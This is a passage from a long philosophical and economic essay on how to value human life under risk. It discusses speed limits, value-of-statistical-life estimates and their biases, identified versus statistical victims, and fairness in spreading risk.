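Many laws set sharp boundaries. A driver just over the alcohol limit is hardly more dangerous than one just under it, but nobody thinks the last drop of alcohol has enormous moral importance. The limit is a convention that people defend by its results. Lexical priority, by contrast, requires the boundary itself to matter a great deal. Stefánsson presents the trilemma as a theoretical problem, and accepts that the precautionary rule may still give better results than cost-benefit analysis where nobody can estimate the probabilities.

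### Setting a speed limit

A transport ministry can usually estimate the risks of a policy. Suppose that raising a speed limit would cause 20 more deaths a year among 30 million drivers and save 2.5 million hours. That is 125,000 hours saved per death, the rate Dye gives for American interstates. Each driver's added risk of death would be about 1 in 1.5 million a year.

Under Lee-Stronach's theory, the answer depends on how the ministry describes the outcomes. It might ignore any particular driver's death, but it can't ignore that somebody will almost certainly die. If it lists outcomes by the number of extra deaths and compares each one's probability with that of the most likely, the outcome in which nobody dies is the one improbable enough to ignore.

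Lazar and Lee-Stronach's ceiling clearly rules out the higher limit, but it is very strict. If all the time saved can never be worth more than 100 points and each death subtracts 1,000, the 20 extra deaths subtract 20,000 points, far more than the time saved can add. The ceiling also rules out any other change that saves only time and causes more than a tenth of an expected death across the whole country. The ministry could also cap the total points subtracted for deaths, but the twentieth victim would then count for less than the first.

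Smith's theory has trouble whether or not the ministry ignores fatal crashes. In his formal system, "either this or that happened" is only as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two. So if a fatal crash is abnormal enough to ignore on every single journey, a fatal crash somewhere in the country is too, even though it is bound to happen. Some drivers are drunk or exhausted, however, and their crashes need little explanation, so the ministry can't ignore those deaths. Comparing deaths first then rules out the higher speed limit, however many hours it saves.

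Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, proposes a different procedure for people with absolute duties. They first discard any action that does too badly, on average, by the standard of duty, and then choose the remaining action with the highest expected value. A ministry could adapt this by ruling out any speed limit that puts a driver at more than some fixed risk, and then weighing deaths against travel time among the remaining limits. This defence would serve a regulator better than the others. But someone has to choose and justify the risk limit in the first step, and the second step gives each life a finite weight.

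Ignoring small risks also has a more modest use as a practical tool. The risk researchers Terje Aven and Seif have defended this use, in an exchange that Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) continue in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* An agency with thousands of chemicals to review and a small staff can sensibly leave the smallest risks until last, if it multiplies each risk by the number of people exposed. This saves its analysts' time, and the agency can look again if more people are exposed.

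Huemer's finite weight is enough to decide the speed limit. If preventing a death is worth W hours of driving time, the ministry compares 20 × W hours with 2.5 million hours, and it keeps the lower limit if W is more than 125,000. It may set W as high as it likes, as long as W is finite.

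## What everyday risk-taking shows about the value of life

The ministry still needs a value for W, and economists usually look for one in what people already do. People who take dangerous work or hurry on the roads are already trading small risks of death for money or time. The same behaviour also supplies the most familiar argument against infinite value:

1. Many people drive to restaurants for pleasure and take riskier jobs for better pay, although they know that doing so slightly raises their chance of dying.
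2. Someone who valued their own life infinitely would never accept a higher chance of death for a nicer meal or a bigger pay packet.
3. So these people either value their lives finitely or act against their own values.

A popular short version of the argument rules out the alternatives to a finite value. Someone could give life no value, which nobody wants. They could give it infinite value, but then they should avoid every treat and outing that carries a risk. Or they could refuse to think in these terms and follow rules about dignity and respect, but then, according to the argument, lives don't count in the decision at all. However, a decision can take account of lives without putting a value on them. The American limits on cotton dust protected thousands of workers, and the regulator didn't need a value of life to set them.

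The second numbered step fails if a death counts as minus infinity. As with the doctor's three drugs, driving and staying at home are then equally bad, so the diner may do either. But the step holds for people who compare chances of death first and everything else second.

### A drive to dinner

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates that 36,640 people died in traffic crashes in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million vehicle miles (*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, 2026). That is 0.011 micromorts a mile. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, but the rate is usually lower in the first half of a year than in the second.

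These rates include pedestrians and cyclists. NHTSA's *Quick Facts 2024* also gives rates for the occupants of each kind of vehicle, which are more relevant to a traveller. The table uses the occupant rates to show the risk of a trip to a restaurant ten miles away, valued at $10 per micromort as in the EPA's example.

| Vehicle | Occupant deaths per 100 million vehicle miles | Micromorts for 20 miles | Cost of the risk |
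|---|---|---|---|
| Light truck (including SUVs and vans) | 0.63 | 0.126 | $1.26 |
| Car | 1.05 | 0.21 | $2.10 |
| Motorcycle | 28.00 | 5.6 | $56 |

A careful traveller faces less risk than the table shows. The rates count all the deaths in a vehicle, so the risk to each of two people sharing a car is also lower. Seat belts make a bigger difference. About 91% of Americans wear one, yet among people who died in cars and light trucks in 2024 and whose belt use was known, 48% were not wearing one. On those figures, a belted traveller faces a little over half the average risk.

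Suppose the diner has food at home, and the evening out is worth $30 more to them than the money and time it takes. If they go by car, they accept 0.21 micromorts for $30, or about $143 a micromort, so they value their own life at no more than about $143 million. This is a ceiling, like the one implied by refusing to buy a road barrier. It rules out an infinite value but allows very high ones, since someone who valued their life at $100 million should still go to dinner.

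Other choices give lower ceilings. Taking a motorcycle instead of the car adds about 5.4 micromorts. Someone who knows this and rides for an extra $30 worth of fun values their life at no more than $5.6 million. City drivers can often reduce their risk by spending more time on a bus or train, but many who could take the bus still drive. Over ten years, the death rate per passenger mile in cars and other light vehicles was more than 20 times the rate for buses and 17 times the rate for passenger trains, according to the National Academies' *Critical Issues in Transportation for 2024 and Beyond* (2024).

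The ceiling also depends on how safe the roads are. *Reported road casualties in Great Britain, provisional estimates* puts Britain's rate at 4.6 deaths per billion vehicle miles in the year to June 2025, which is less than half the American rate. A British diner who drives the same distance for the same pleasure therefore reveals a ceiling more than twice as high. The difference comes from safer roads and doesn't mean that British people value their lives more.

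### How economists turn choices into a figure

To get an estimate instead of a ceiling, economists also need to observe people who turned the risk down, and they usually do this with wages. Suppose two jobs require the same skills, but one kills 2 workers in 100,000 each year, while the other kills 7 and pays $500 more. Workers who take the dangerous job accept 50 extra micromorts for $500, so they value a micromort at $10 or less, while those who turn it down value one at $10 or more. The employer has to offer enough to fill the posts, so the extra pay reflects the views of workers who find the two jobs about equally attractive, and their VSL is $10 million.

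Real jobs differ in many other ways. Economists deal with this by running a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each factor adds to pay when the others stay the same:

annual pay = *a* + *b* × (yearly risk of death) + *c* × schooling + *d* × experience + … + error

Here *b* is the VSL. If *b* is $10 million, then of two workers who match on everything else in the equation, the one with an extra 1 in 100,000 risk of death earns $100 more. The estimate depends on which variables the economist includes. Workers in dangerous jobs also suffer more nonfatal injuries, and if the equation leaves these out, *b* will include the extra pay for the risk of injury as well as for the risk of death.

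Regulators then take a figure from people who accepted risks for money and apply it to people who would pay to avoid them. Broughel (2020), in *Rethinking the Value of Life*, explains that the amount a rational worker would accept to take a small risk should roughly equal the amount the worker would pay to avoid it. In practice the two amounts often differ, and Paul Dolan and colleagues, in *Valuing Lives and Life Years* (2008), report that they do so by a factor of two to eight, probably because people mind a loss more than they welcome an equal gain.

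The largest review of such estimates is *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment*, published in 2025 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. It draws on 277 studies from 49 countries and takes its main figures from about 2,400 estimates published since 2009. For the United States, the OECD's *Meta-analysis method and preliminary unadjusted VSL estimates* gives a mean of $7.2 million in 2022 dollars (95% confidence interval $5.4 million to $8.9 million), before any adjustment for particular policies. The mean for low- and middle-income countries is $0.9 million.

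Newer studies of what people actually did produce much lower values than older ones. According to the OECD's *Sources and characteristics of meta-data on VSL*, the estimates in 55 such studies since 2009 average $6.5 million, compared with $12.9 million in earlier ones. Nine of the newer studies look at purchases, and the rest at wages. Better data may explain part of the fall, but the averages don't allow for differences in income between the countries and years covered.

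### Speed limits and soldiers

Speed limits, like wages, provide evidence about the value of life. *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life* (2004), by Orley Ashenfelter and Michael Greenstone, is the source of Dye's figure of 125,000 hours saved per death. The 1987 law that allowed higher limits didn't cover urban interstates, and some states kept the old limit, so Ashenfelter and Greenstone could separate the effect of the change from other influences on road deaths. Where the limit rose by 10 miles an hour, average speeds rose by only about 2.5 miles an hour, but the death rate rose by about 35%.

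Travellers therefore gained about seven and a half minutes for each micromort. A state that knowingly made this exchange valued a life at $1.54 million or less in 1997 prices, or about $2.8 million in the OECD's 2022 dollars. That ceiling is well below the OECD's range for the United States. But it applies to state governments, which had to choose before anyone knew how many people the new limit would kill. If they expected fewer deaths, they expected to save more time per death, and their true ceiling was higher.

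Soldiers have a clearer view of the danger. In *The Heterogeneous Value of a Statistical Life* (2021), Kyle Greenberg, Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied 430,000 US soldiers deciding whether to re-enlist between 2002 and 2010. The Army's retention bonuses varied a good deal, and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan made some jobs far more dangerous than others. If a $5,000 bonus raises re-enlistment as much as a certain fall in the death rate does, undecided soldiers value the two about equally. This method gave an average VSL of between $500,000 and $900,000, about a tenth of the usual civilian figure.

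Soldiers are mostly young and have already chosen a dangerous career, so nobody should use this figure for the whole population. Wage studies have a similar problem, though, because people who mind danger least are the most likely to take dangerous jobs.

### Missing studies

The published figures may also be too high because low ones go unpublished. A wage regression sometimes produces a negative VSL, which implies that workers accept lower pay for more dangerous jobs. A researcher who gets this result may assume it is a mistake and try again. Statisticians look for the missing results by comparing precise studies with imprecise ones. Imprecise estimates should fall on both sides of the true value, so if nearly all of them are higher than the precise ones, low estimates have probably been left out.

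*Are estimates of the value of a statistical life exaggerated?* (Doucouliagos, Stanley and Giles, 2012) found that correcting for publication selection bias lowers the average estimate from wage studies by 70% to 80%. *Publication Selection Biases in Stated Preference Estimates* (Masterman and Viscusi, 2020) attributes about 90% of the average published survey estimate to the same bias. Cuts of this size would reduce the OECD's American figure from $7.2 million to between $0.7 million and $2.2 million, a range consistent with the speed limit study and not far from the Army one.

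The corrections may go too far when applied to recent work. In *The Role of Publication Selection Bias*, Viscusi finds that American wage studies based on a newer and fuller count of workplace deaths give higher values after correction, and that the bias in a large sample of these studies isn't statistically significant. The choice of estimates also matters. In another article, Viscusi found much more bias among the "best" estimates from each study than among all the estimates researchers had reported.

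The OECD included unpublished papers and negative estimates in its review but made no correction. It argues that the tests are unreliable, partly because many surveys don't allow negative answers, so the absence of negative values proves nothing. It adds that no existing guidance recommends a correction. The first reason is fair, but the second is weak when the possible error is so large. It seems hard to rule out either $2 million or $9 million as the American VSL on this evidence.

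None of this supports the claim that a life is infinitely valuable. If the published figures are too high, people accept risks for even less money than economists thought.

### What surveys measure

Surveys avoid some of the problems with wages because researchers can ask a cross-section of the public about an exactly described risk. But people often give much the same answer whatever the size of the risk. Someone who offers $50 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000 has a VSL of $5 million. If the same person also offers $50 to remove a risk of 1 in 10,000, the VSL is $500,000. The result therefore depends largely on which risk the researcher asks about. Dolan and colleagues conclude that surveys can generate almost any value in this way. They cite a study by William Desvousges and colleagues, who asked people what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds and got almost identical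 amounts.

A few outliers can also dominate an average. The OECD excluded 1.4% of the newer survey estimates as implausibly extreme, which lowered the mean from $60 million to $7.3 million. Repeating a survey doesn't always give a similar result either. James Hammitt and colleagues ran the same survey in China twice, 11 years apart, and the VSL rose by a factor of 25. Rising incomes could explain this only if the value people put on safety grew about three times as fast as their incomes.

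Defenders of surveys can point out that better ones use diagrams to explain small probabilities and check whether people offer more for larger reductions in risk. They can add that newer surveys give a figure of $7.3 million, close to the $6.5 million from newer studies of actual behaviour. But Masterman and Viscusi suggest that American figures may serve as an anchor for survey research in other rich countries, so researchers may be keeping results that look familiar and discarding those that don't. If so, the two methods agree partly because survey results were selected to match existing figures, which makes the agreement weaker evidence that the surveys are accurate.

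So surveys give little reason for confidence in any particular number. They are better evidence that people will name a limited sum for a small reduction in risk, even when nothing forces them to keep the sum small. The bird study is a reason for caution here too. People who hardly notice the difference between 2,000 birds and 200,000 may be expressing general support for a good cause, and a $50 donation doesn't show how much the donor thinks the cause is worth.

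### Ignorance

People may drive to dinner without thinking about death, in which case we can't infer from the trip how they value their lives. Seat belts show how misleading behaviour can be. Suppose that fastening a belt for both halves of the 20-mile trip takes six seconds and removes a tenth of a micromort. Someone who values time at $20 an hour and leaves the belt off to save those seconds is behaving as if their life were worth about $330,000. It is much more likely that they find the belt uncomfortable, have never got into the habit, or don't believe they will crash.

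Such errors also distort wage studies. If workers accept $100 for a risk they believe is 1 in 200,000, they are valuing their lives at $20 million. An economist who knows that the true risk is 1 in 100,000 will report a value of $10 million.

The objection weakens the figures more than it weakens the argument against infinite value. A diner who learns that the trip carries a risk of death of about 1 in 5 million will almost certainly still go, and the statisticians who compile road-death figures still make such trips. Over a whole year, the risk is larger. Traffic killed 11.54 Americans per 100,000 in 2024, an average of 115 micromorts each, or $1,150 a year at $10 a micromort. That serious cost might persuade some people to drive less or buy a safer car, but hardly anyone would give up all unnecessary travel.

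### Few alternatives

A miner's child in a poor town with one large employer may go into the mine because there is no other work. This choice shows how badly the family needs money, rather than a considered judgement about what the miner's life is worth. Anderson's objection about workers who take dangerous jobs to support a family applies most strongly here.

Economists reply that a wage premium doesn't require every worker to have good alternatives. If enough workers can leave, employers have to pay extra for danger, and those who can't leave receive the premium too. Where few workers can leave, the premium shrinks, and studies will report a value that is too low. This defends the method well in competitive labour markets, but it implies that figures from other markets partly measure bargaining power.

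The restaurant example avoids the problem, because nobody has to eat out. Eating out is also harder to excuse under the *Shem Aryeh*, because the diner is more like the tourist than like the merchant.

### Weakness of will

The third step of the argument doesn't rule out that people act against their own values. Smokers often value their health far more than their smoking suggests, and many say so. A defender of infinite value could likewise argue that people who drive to dinner know that life matters more than anything else, but take the risk because death on the road seems remote and the restaurant is close.

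People who act from weakness of will usually show signs of it, though. Smokers regret smoking, try to stop and hope that their children never start. People who drive to dinner and get home safely don't regret the trip. They plan such trips days in advance, recommend the restaurant to friends and drive their children to birthday parties. If taking these risks is weakness of will, nearly everyone is weak-willed all the time and hardly anyone notices. Most rabbis permit risks that people customarily accept, so they don't consider it a failing either.

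The reply shows that people value their lives finitely, on reflection as well as in practice, but it doesn't prove that their lives *are* finitely valuable. People can undervalue things, and someone who believes on religious grounds that life has infinite worth needn't treat a majority's behaviour as evidence. But that person has to say that almost everyone is wrong to drive for pleasure, or explain why such trips are permissible. Ettlinger and Bleich took the second option, which led to the thresholds and their difficulties.

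### Risks to other people

The most serious limit on the argument as a guide to policy is that, even if people are entitled to put a finite value on their own lives, it doesn't follow that a government or a company may apply that value to them. A worker who accepts $100 for a risk has agreed to the bargain, but a family living downwind of a factory hasn't, and could reasonably say that the price other people accept is irrelevant.

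Driving puts other people at risk as well as the driver. NHTSA counted 7,080 pedestrians and 1,103 cyclists among the 39,254 people who died on American roads in 2024. Averaged over all vehicle miles, a 20-mile trip carries a chance of about 1 in 20 million that a pedestrian or cyclist will die, whoever is at fault. In crashes involving large trucks, 70% of the dead were in other vehicles and only 17% were in the truck. If strangers' lives were infinitely valuable, nobody could justify imposing these risks for a meal or a parcel, yet most people think that a careful driver does nothing wrong.

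That judgement may not be very reliable. In The War on Cars' podcast *Rethinking Criminal Consequences for Drivers Who Kill*, a speaker describes studies in which the psychologist Ian Walker found that people tolerate risks from driving that they would not tolerate elsewhere. He compared, for example, smoking at a school gate with running a car there. If people tolerate the risks of driving more readily because it is familiar, we should hesitate to judge other dangers by our attitude to it.

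A better defence is that road risks are roughly mutual. Most adults both drive and walk near traffic, and even people who never drive rely on ambulances and deliveries. Each person exposes others to a small danger and gets much the same benefit in return. This could justify ordinary traffic without anyone's explicit consent, as long as the benefit is worth more to each person than the risk. It also fits Keating's suggestion that people should judge driving as a whole practice. The defence doesn't extend easily to the factory, where the neighbours bear most of the danger and the customers live elsewhere.

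Private choices can also be a poor guide to how the public should spend its money. Broughel imagines a dying billionaire with no heirs who would spend an entire fortune on a few more hours of life support. The billionaire loses nothing, because the money will soon be useless to them. The same money could keep hundreds of other people alive for much longer, and a government that copied the billionaire's priorities would let them die. The example is extreme, and small risks to healthy people don't raise the problem in this form, but it shows that what a person would pay to stay alive doesn't determine what others should pay.

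Politicians sometimes skip these steps. In March 2020, the US senator Ron Johnson argued against shutting down the economy to slow COVID-19. *To Kill or Let Die* (Keane, 2022) quotes him comparing the disease with the tens of thousands of deaths on the highways, saying, "It's a risk we accept so we can move about." Johnson was right that Americans don't close the roads to save every life. But he also said that 97% to 99% of people would get through the disease, which implies that each infected person faced at least a 1% risk of death, or 10,000 micromorts. That is as much as an average American faces from nearly 90 years of road traffic. An infected person could also infect people who had stayed at home to avoid the disease. Accepting the risk of driving to dinner doesn't commit anyone to accepting a risk that large, or to imposing it on their neighbours.

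## Whether a known death and a spread-out risk are the same loss

Someone who drives to dinner accepts a tiny chance of death for a good meal, but no amount of money would persuade the same person to accept certain death. A government that builds a long tunnel faces both small risks and near-certain deaths. Each worker takes a small risk for extra pay, yet the ministry can be almost sure that a few of them will die. The tunnel may look well worth building if the ministry prices the risks, but it seems that no tunnel could be worth building if it prices the deaths.

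Broome (1978), in *Trying to Value a Life*, turned this into a paradox about cost-benefit analysis. He treated the analysis as a compensation test, which a project passes if the winners would pay more for their gains than the losers would need as compensation. For simplicity, he supposed that anyone the project kills dies at once and can't leave money to anyone. No finite sum can then compensate the victim, so a single death gives the project an infinite cost. The test would reject a project that killed one person even if it spared millions of people great suffering, and Broome thought that couldn't be right.

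### Mishan's way out

The economist E. J. Mishan had admitted the difficulty in a 1969 textbook, *Cost-Benefit Analysis*, and offered a way round it. For most projects, nobody can name in advance the people who might be killed, so he proposed pricing the added risks instead of the deaths, much as Schelling had suggested a year earlier. Mishan knew that people might misjudge a risk, but he pointed out that economists assume, if only as "a canon of faith", that each person knows their own interest best.

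Broome attacked this with a series of cases. In one, a government proposes to close the only treatment centre for a rare disease that is fatal if untreated. Only a government laboratory can diagnose the disease, and it will report some results tomorrow. Today nobody knows who is ill, so everyone would accept a modest sum to bear the risk of being a victim. Tomorrow the patients will know, and no sum would be enough for them. The closure would therefore pass the test today but fail it by an infinite margin tomorrow.

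In one variant, a computer has already put the names in a sealed box, and the closure passes as long as nobody opens it. In another, officials have read the names but haven't told the patients, who will still accept a small payment.

Broome also compares a project that will kill one known person with another that will kill a thousand people whom nobody can identify in advance. By Mishan's method, the second project is better. If people can't tell a one in ten million chance of death from no chance at all, they will ask for no compensation to accept it. The method would then assign no cost to killing five people at random in a country of 50 million.

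In Broome's view, the method takes advantage of people's ignorance. The person who is going to die has an interest in refusing every offer, and accepts one only because they don't know they will die. The government doesn't know who will die either, but it knows that someone will. Broome therefore distinguished an ex ante valuation, which relies on people's choices before anyone knows the outcome, from an ex post valuation, which counts what actually happens to them. He held that only the ex post figure values the project itself, while the ex ante figure values the expectations the project creates.

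The treatment centre is a persuasive case because the officials gain by hurrying or keeping quiet. The tunnel is different, since no laboratory could determine which worker a rock will hit in three years. Broome replies that it makes no difference whether anyone could remove the ignorance, because particular people will die either way. He is right that they will die uncompensated. But the charge of unfairness is harder to make about the tunnel, because the workers know everything about the risk that the ministry knows.

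### Roses, bequests and regrets

Broome didn't conclude that life is infinitely valuable. He imagines a compensation test that uses roses instead of money. Perhaps no number of roses would make up for a day of rain, but nobody would infer that a dry day has infinite value. Roses are a poor measure of large losses, and money, though better, is "not long enough to encompass life and death".

This also resolves the paradox. If the winners can compensate every loser, and do, the project is good. If they can't, the test is inconclusive, because a project that harms some people may still be an improvement overall. This kind of cost-benefit analysis therefore can't be used to judge any project that kills someone. Broome still rejects the compensation test and, in *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon*, criticises the EPA for relying on it in 2023 to value deaths from climate change.

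Linnerooth (1982), in *Murdering Statistical Lives*, found a flaw in the comparison with roses. Rain doesn't make a rose worth less, and anyone with too many roses could sell them. But money loses its value to a person who is about to die, and the dying can't exchange it for anything they could use afterwards. Linnerooth suggests comparing money to a rare rose that needs sun to survive. The rose lasts a few hours in drizzle and a few seconds in a downpour, so the worse the weather, the less the rose can make up for it.

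The *Journal of Public Economics* published Broome's paper and, in 1979, several replies to it. In *Trying to value a life*, Jones-Lee (1979) objected that money isn't worthless to most people at death, because they have families they can leave it to. He argued that it is easy to build paradoxes about selfish people who are about to die, but much harder to find real projects that cause the same outrage. Linnerooth accepted the point about families but thought it made only a difference of degree, since people with dependants usually want to stay alive to look after them.

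A model by the economist Allan Feldman, in *Probabilistic Value of Life vs. Deterministic Value of Time* (1997), supports Linnerooth. It describes someone who has $25,000 to live on, cares about their heirs and has a VSL of $5 million. This person would be indifferent between living and dying if their estate received another $67.5 million. So a wish to leave money can make the price of a certain death finite, as Jones-Lee said, but here it is still more than 13 times the VSL. Oddly, people in the model who care more about their heirs have a lower VSL. In one example it falls from $1 million to $400,000 as this concern doubles, and Feldman takes such results as a reason to abandon the whole method.

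James Buchanan and Roger Faith defended the use of a value of life in cost-benefit analysis in *Trying Again to Value a Life* (1979). Ten years earlier, in *Cost and Choice*, Buchanan had argued that the cost of a decision is whatever the chooser expects to give up at the moment of choosing. On that view, a worker who accepts $900 for a risk has settled what the risk costs. If the worker dies the next year, that doesn't show the figure was wrong, just as losing a bet doesn't show the odds were bad. This is a good defence of the worker's bargain, but it is less convincing for a government, which chooses for everyone at once and knows when it chooses that somebody will die.

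### Why no sum is enough for a large risk

Some simple algebra shows how a life of finite value can lead to an infinite price. Let utility measure how good an outcome is for a person. Suppose that death has a utility of 0, and that being alive with wealth *w* has a utility of

1 − 100,000 ÷ *w*

Someone with $1 million then has a utility of 0.9, so they would lose 0.9 by dying. Each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. With $10 million their utility would be 0.99, and no amount of money would bring it to 1.

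Now offer this person a sum C to accept a probability *p* of death. They come out even if their expected utility stays at 0.9:

(1 − *p*) × (1 − 100,000 ÷ (1,000,000 + C)) = 0.9

Solving for C gives

C = 900,000*p* ÷ (0.1 − *p*)

| Risk of death | Required compensation | Compensation per expected death |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $901 | about $9 million |
| 1% | $100,000 | $10 million |
| 5% | $900,000 | $18 million |
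| 9% | $8.1 million | $90 million |
| 10% or more | no sum is enough | – |

At a 10% risk, the person has a 90% chance of living to enjoy the money, and even unlimited wealth has a utility below 1. Their expected utility is therefore below the 0.9 they started with. At higher risks it is even lower.

The price rises for two reasons. A person who has already received a lot of money gets less out of each further dollar, and the greater the risk, the less likely they are to live to spend it. Hammitt and Treich call the second reason the "dead-anyway effect". In the model used earlier, where every dollar was equally useful to a living person, only certain death was beyond compensation. Here, no amount of money is enough once the risk reaches 10%. Linnerooth thinks real people probably also have a limit short of certain death. But the loss from dying is 0.9 in every row of the table, so the person's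 life still has a finite value.

The payment for a small risk is a good guide to that value. For someone with $1 million, an extra dollar adds one ten-millionth of a unit of utility. Dividing 0.9 by that amount gives $9 million, the figure in the top row. Linnerooth concludes from a similar model that payments are a sound measure when risks are small but a misleading one when they are large. Linnerooth's position is better than Broome's in 1978, when he called the ex ante valuation of a death "worthless". In his 2022 lecture, Broome grants that such payments give useful information about how much people value their own lives.

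In the same model, suppose that the person with $1 million will certainly die without a rescue. They would pay at most $900,000 for it, because the formula treats life with only $100,000 as no better than death. Few people would agree with the formula there, and Linnerooth notes that some may find life worth living however deep their debts. If 10,000 such people each faced a 1 in 10,000 risk instead, each would pay about $899 to be rid of it, or about $9 million altogether. Concentrating the danger on one known person thus raises the measured cost of causing a death from about $9 million to infinity, but cuts the measured benefit of preventing one from about $9 million to $900,000.

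Hammitt and Treich found that cost-benefit analysis does not consistently favour identified lives. Information about who is at risk can raise or lower the total amount people would pay for protection. So cost-benefit analysis can't explain why a community will spend millions to rescue a trapped miner but refuse to buy a guardrail.

### Experiments on identified victims

Psychologists have looked for the explanation in sympathy. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic reported the best-known experiment in *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007). They paid people $5 for an unrelated task and then invited them to give some of it to a charity working in Africa. People who read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl, gave $2.38 on average, while people who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14. A third group read both and gave $1.43, so the statistics seem to have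 made Rokia's story less moving.

The two appeals differed in many ways besides identification, since one had a face and a story and the other had numbers. An earlier experiment by Small and Loewenstein, *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (2003), is closer to Broome's sealed box. Some participants lost their money at random, and others who had kept theirs could share it with one of the losers. In one version the recipient's number had already been drawn when the giver decided, and in the other it was drawn immediately afterwards. The givers knew nothing about the recipient in either version, but they gave more when the number had already been drawn.

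People's willingness to help depends on how many people are in need, as well as on whether they are identified. *Valuing life* (Slovic, 2024) describes an Israeli study in which Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov showed some people a photograph of eight children who needed $300,000 for cancer treatment. Others saw a photograph of just one of the children, who was said to need the same amount, and they gave much more. When Kogut and Ritov instead asked people to choose between one child and a group, people favored the group.

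David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, in a study Slovic also describes, asked people how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk and 100,000 when 290,000 were at risk, so the implied value of a life fell from $1,111 to $100. Respondents seem to have been thinking about the share of the group that the grant would save. This may also help explain the appeal of a single victim, since rescuing the only person in danger saves the whole group.

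These effects may be weaker than the famous experiments suggest. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley (2016) combined the results of many studies and found that identifying a victim had only a very small average effect. When Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2023) repeated the Rokia experiment with about 1,000 people, they found no support for its original result.

Even a strong effect would be poor evidence that an identified death is a greater loss. People who give less after learning that millions of others are hungry have not found a reason to care less about Rokia. If their preference for one child over eight disappears as soon as they compare the two, they probably don't endorse it. Defending special treatment for known victims requires a moral argument as well as a psychological one.

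### The duty to rescue

Most people think Fred must save the drowning baby, and they would say the same about a miner trapped underground. It doesn't seem to matter whether the rescuer knows who the victim is. Linnerooth points out that people respond the same way to a ship lost at sea whether or not there is a passenger list. They may be responding to the knowledge that someone is in grave danger now and that help could still arrive in time.

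The legal scholar Charles Fried, whose argument Linnerooth discusses, tried to explain why it might matter whether we know who will die. He argued that we can have love and friendship only with particular people, whereas justice and fairness govern how we treat strangers we know only as statistics. If we turn away from a person in front of us, we refuse to recognise an individual. But Fried saw a serious objection. A hospital with a little serum might have to choose between curing patients who are dying today and vaccinating people who would otherwise catch the disease. Anyone it fails to vaccinate will soon be an identifiable dying patient too. If identity matters, it is hard to see why it should matter only on the day the hospital chooses.

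Failing to rescue someone is also very different from killing them. Linnerooth cites James Blumstein, who observed in 1976 that the US Supreme Court required courts to consider each defendant individually before imposing a death sentence, but had not read the constitution as guaranteeing public money for a haemophiliac who would die without treatment. Most of Broome's examples are projects that kill people, so some of their force comes from the rule against killing. Deciding not to buy a guardrail is closer to failing to rescue someone.

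The duty to rescue conflicts with prevention when both depend on the same money. Suppose a mine with 1,000 workers has a safety fund that can pay for either a rescue team, expected to save one life over the next ten years, or stronger roof supports, expected to save five. If the miners vote before anyone goes underground, each should choose the supports, which give them a 5 in 1,000 chance of being saved instead of 1 in 1,000. Milton Weinstein and colleagues, whom Linnerooth quotes, recommend valuing kidney dialysis in the same way, by asking people what it would be worth to them before they know whether they will fall ill.

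Three years later the roof falls in one of the tunnels, and the other miners can hear a man knocking. The fund could still save him if it cancelled the rest of the roof supports. Almost nobody could hear him and do nothing, and a town that did might lose a kind of trust that its people value. But cancelling the supports would probably kill several others later, and they would be just as real to their workmates. Howard Raiffa, a pioneer of decision analysis, asked Linnerooth whether choices like this amount to "murdering statistical lives". The duty to rescue is easy to defend when the alternative is a cure for headaches or a cheaper road, but much harder when it is saving more people later.

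### Fairness in spreading risk

Fairness is another reason to treat the two kinds of loss differently. Suppose two patients will die without a drug, and a doctor has only one dose. The doctor could choose who gets it or toss a coin. One patient dies either way, so the two methods have the same expected value. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that the coin is better because it gives both patients a chance.

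Broome accepts in his 2022 lecture that fairness is a good reason to prefer a widely shared risk to one that falls on a single person. He doesn't think it shows that the single death is a greater loss, because he separates fairness from how much good an option does, as he does with scarce treatments.

Linnerooth's main example is an oil-fired power station. Its smoke will expose many people in the region to a small risk, and its machinery will expose a few workers to a larger one. The budget can pay for either cleaner chimneys or safer machinery, and the chimneys would save more years of life. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney would favour the workers, because he thought it fairer to balance risks among the people involved. But someone who didn't know whether they would be a worker or a neighbour would choose the chimneys, since that gives them the better chance of a long life. The economist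 John Harsanyi thought that public decisions should follow the preferences of a person in this position.

Balancing risks also makes the number of deaths less predictable. If one of two people is certain to die and the other is safe, there will be exactly one death. If each has an independent 50% chance of dying, there is a 25% chance that both will die and a 25% chance that neither will. The expected number of deaths is the same, but Keeney showed that a planner who prefers equal risks must accept this kind of gamble. That preference can conflict with wanting to avoid disasters that kill many people at once.

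In 1982 Britain's National Radiological Protection Board had to value the harm from radiation leaks. It concluded that a given number of deaths would be much less bad if the risk were spread across the country than if it fell on the people living near a nuclear plant. Spreading the risk might also be fairer, but the Board reached its conclusion by adding up the compensation people would require, which rises faster than the risk. Broome calls this reasoning "specious", since what it takes to compensate someone has nothing to do with what is fair to them. If the neighbours, unlike everyone else in the country, got cheap electricity and jobs from the plant, fairness might be a reason for them to bear more of the risk, but the total compensation required would still be lower if the risk were spread.

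### Objections before and after the event

Some philosophers apply T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. Each person's objection is weighed separately, so a million small objections don't combine to outweigh a single large one. Li's argument about Fred and Keating's about the television technician both follow this pattern.

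Contractualists disagree about how strongly someone can object to a risk. On the ex ante view, the objection is weaker when the probability of harm is lower, so a person with a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying has a much weaker complaint than a person who is sure to die. On the ex post view, whoever dies has a full-strength complaint, even if nobody can say in advance who it will be. Sophia Reibetanz defended the ex post view in *Contractualism and Aggregation* (1998).

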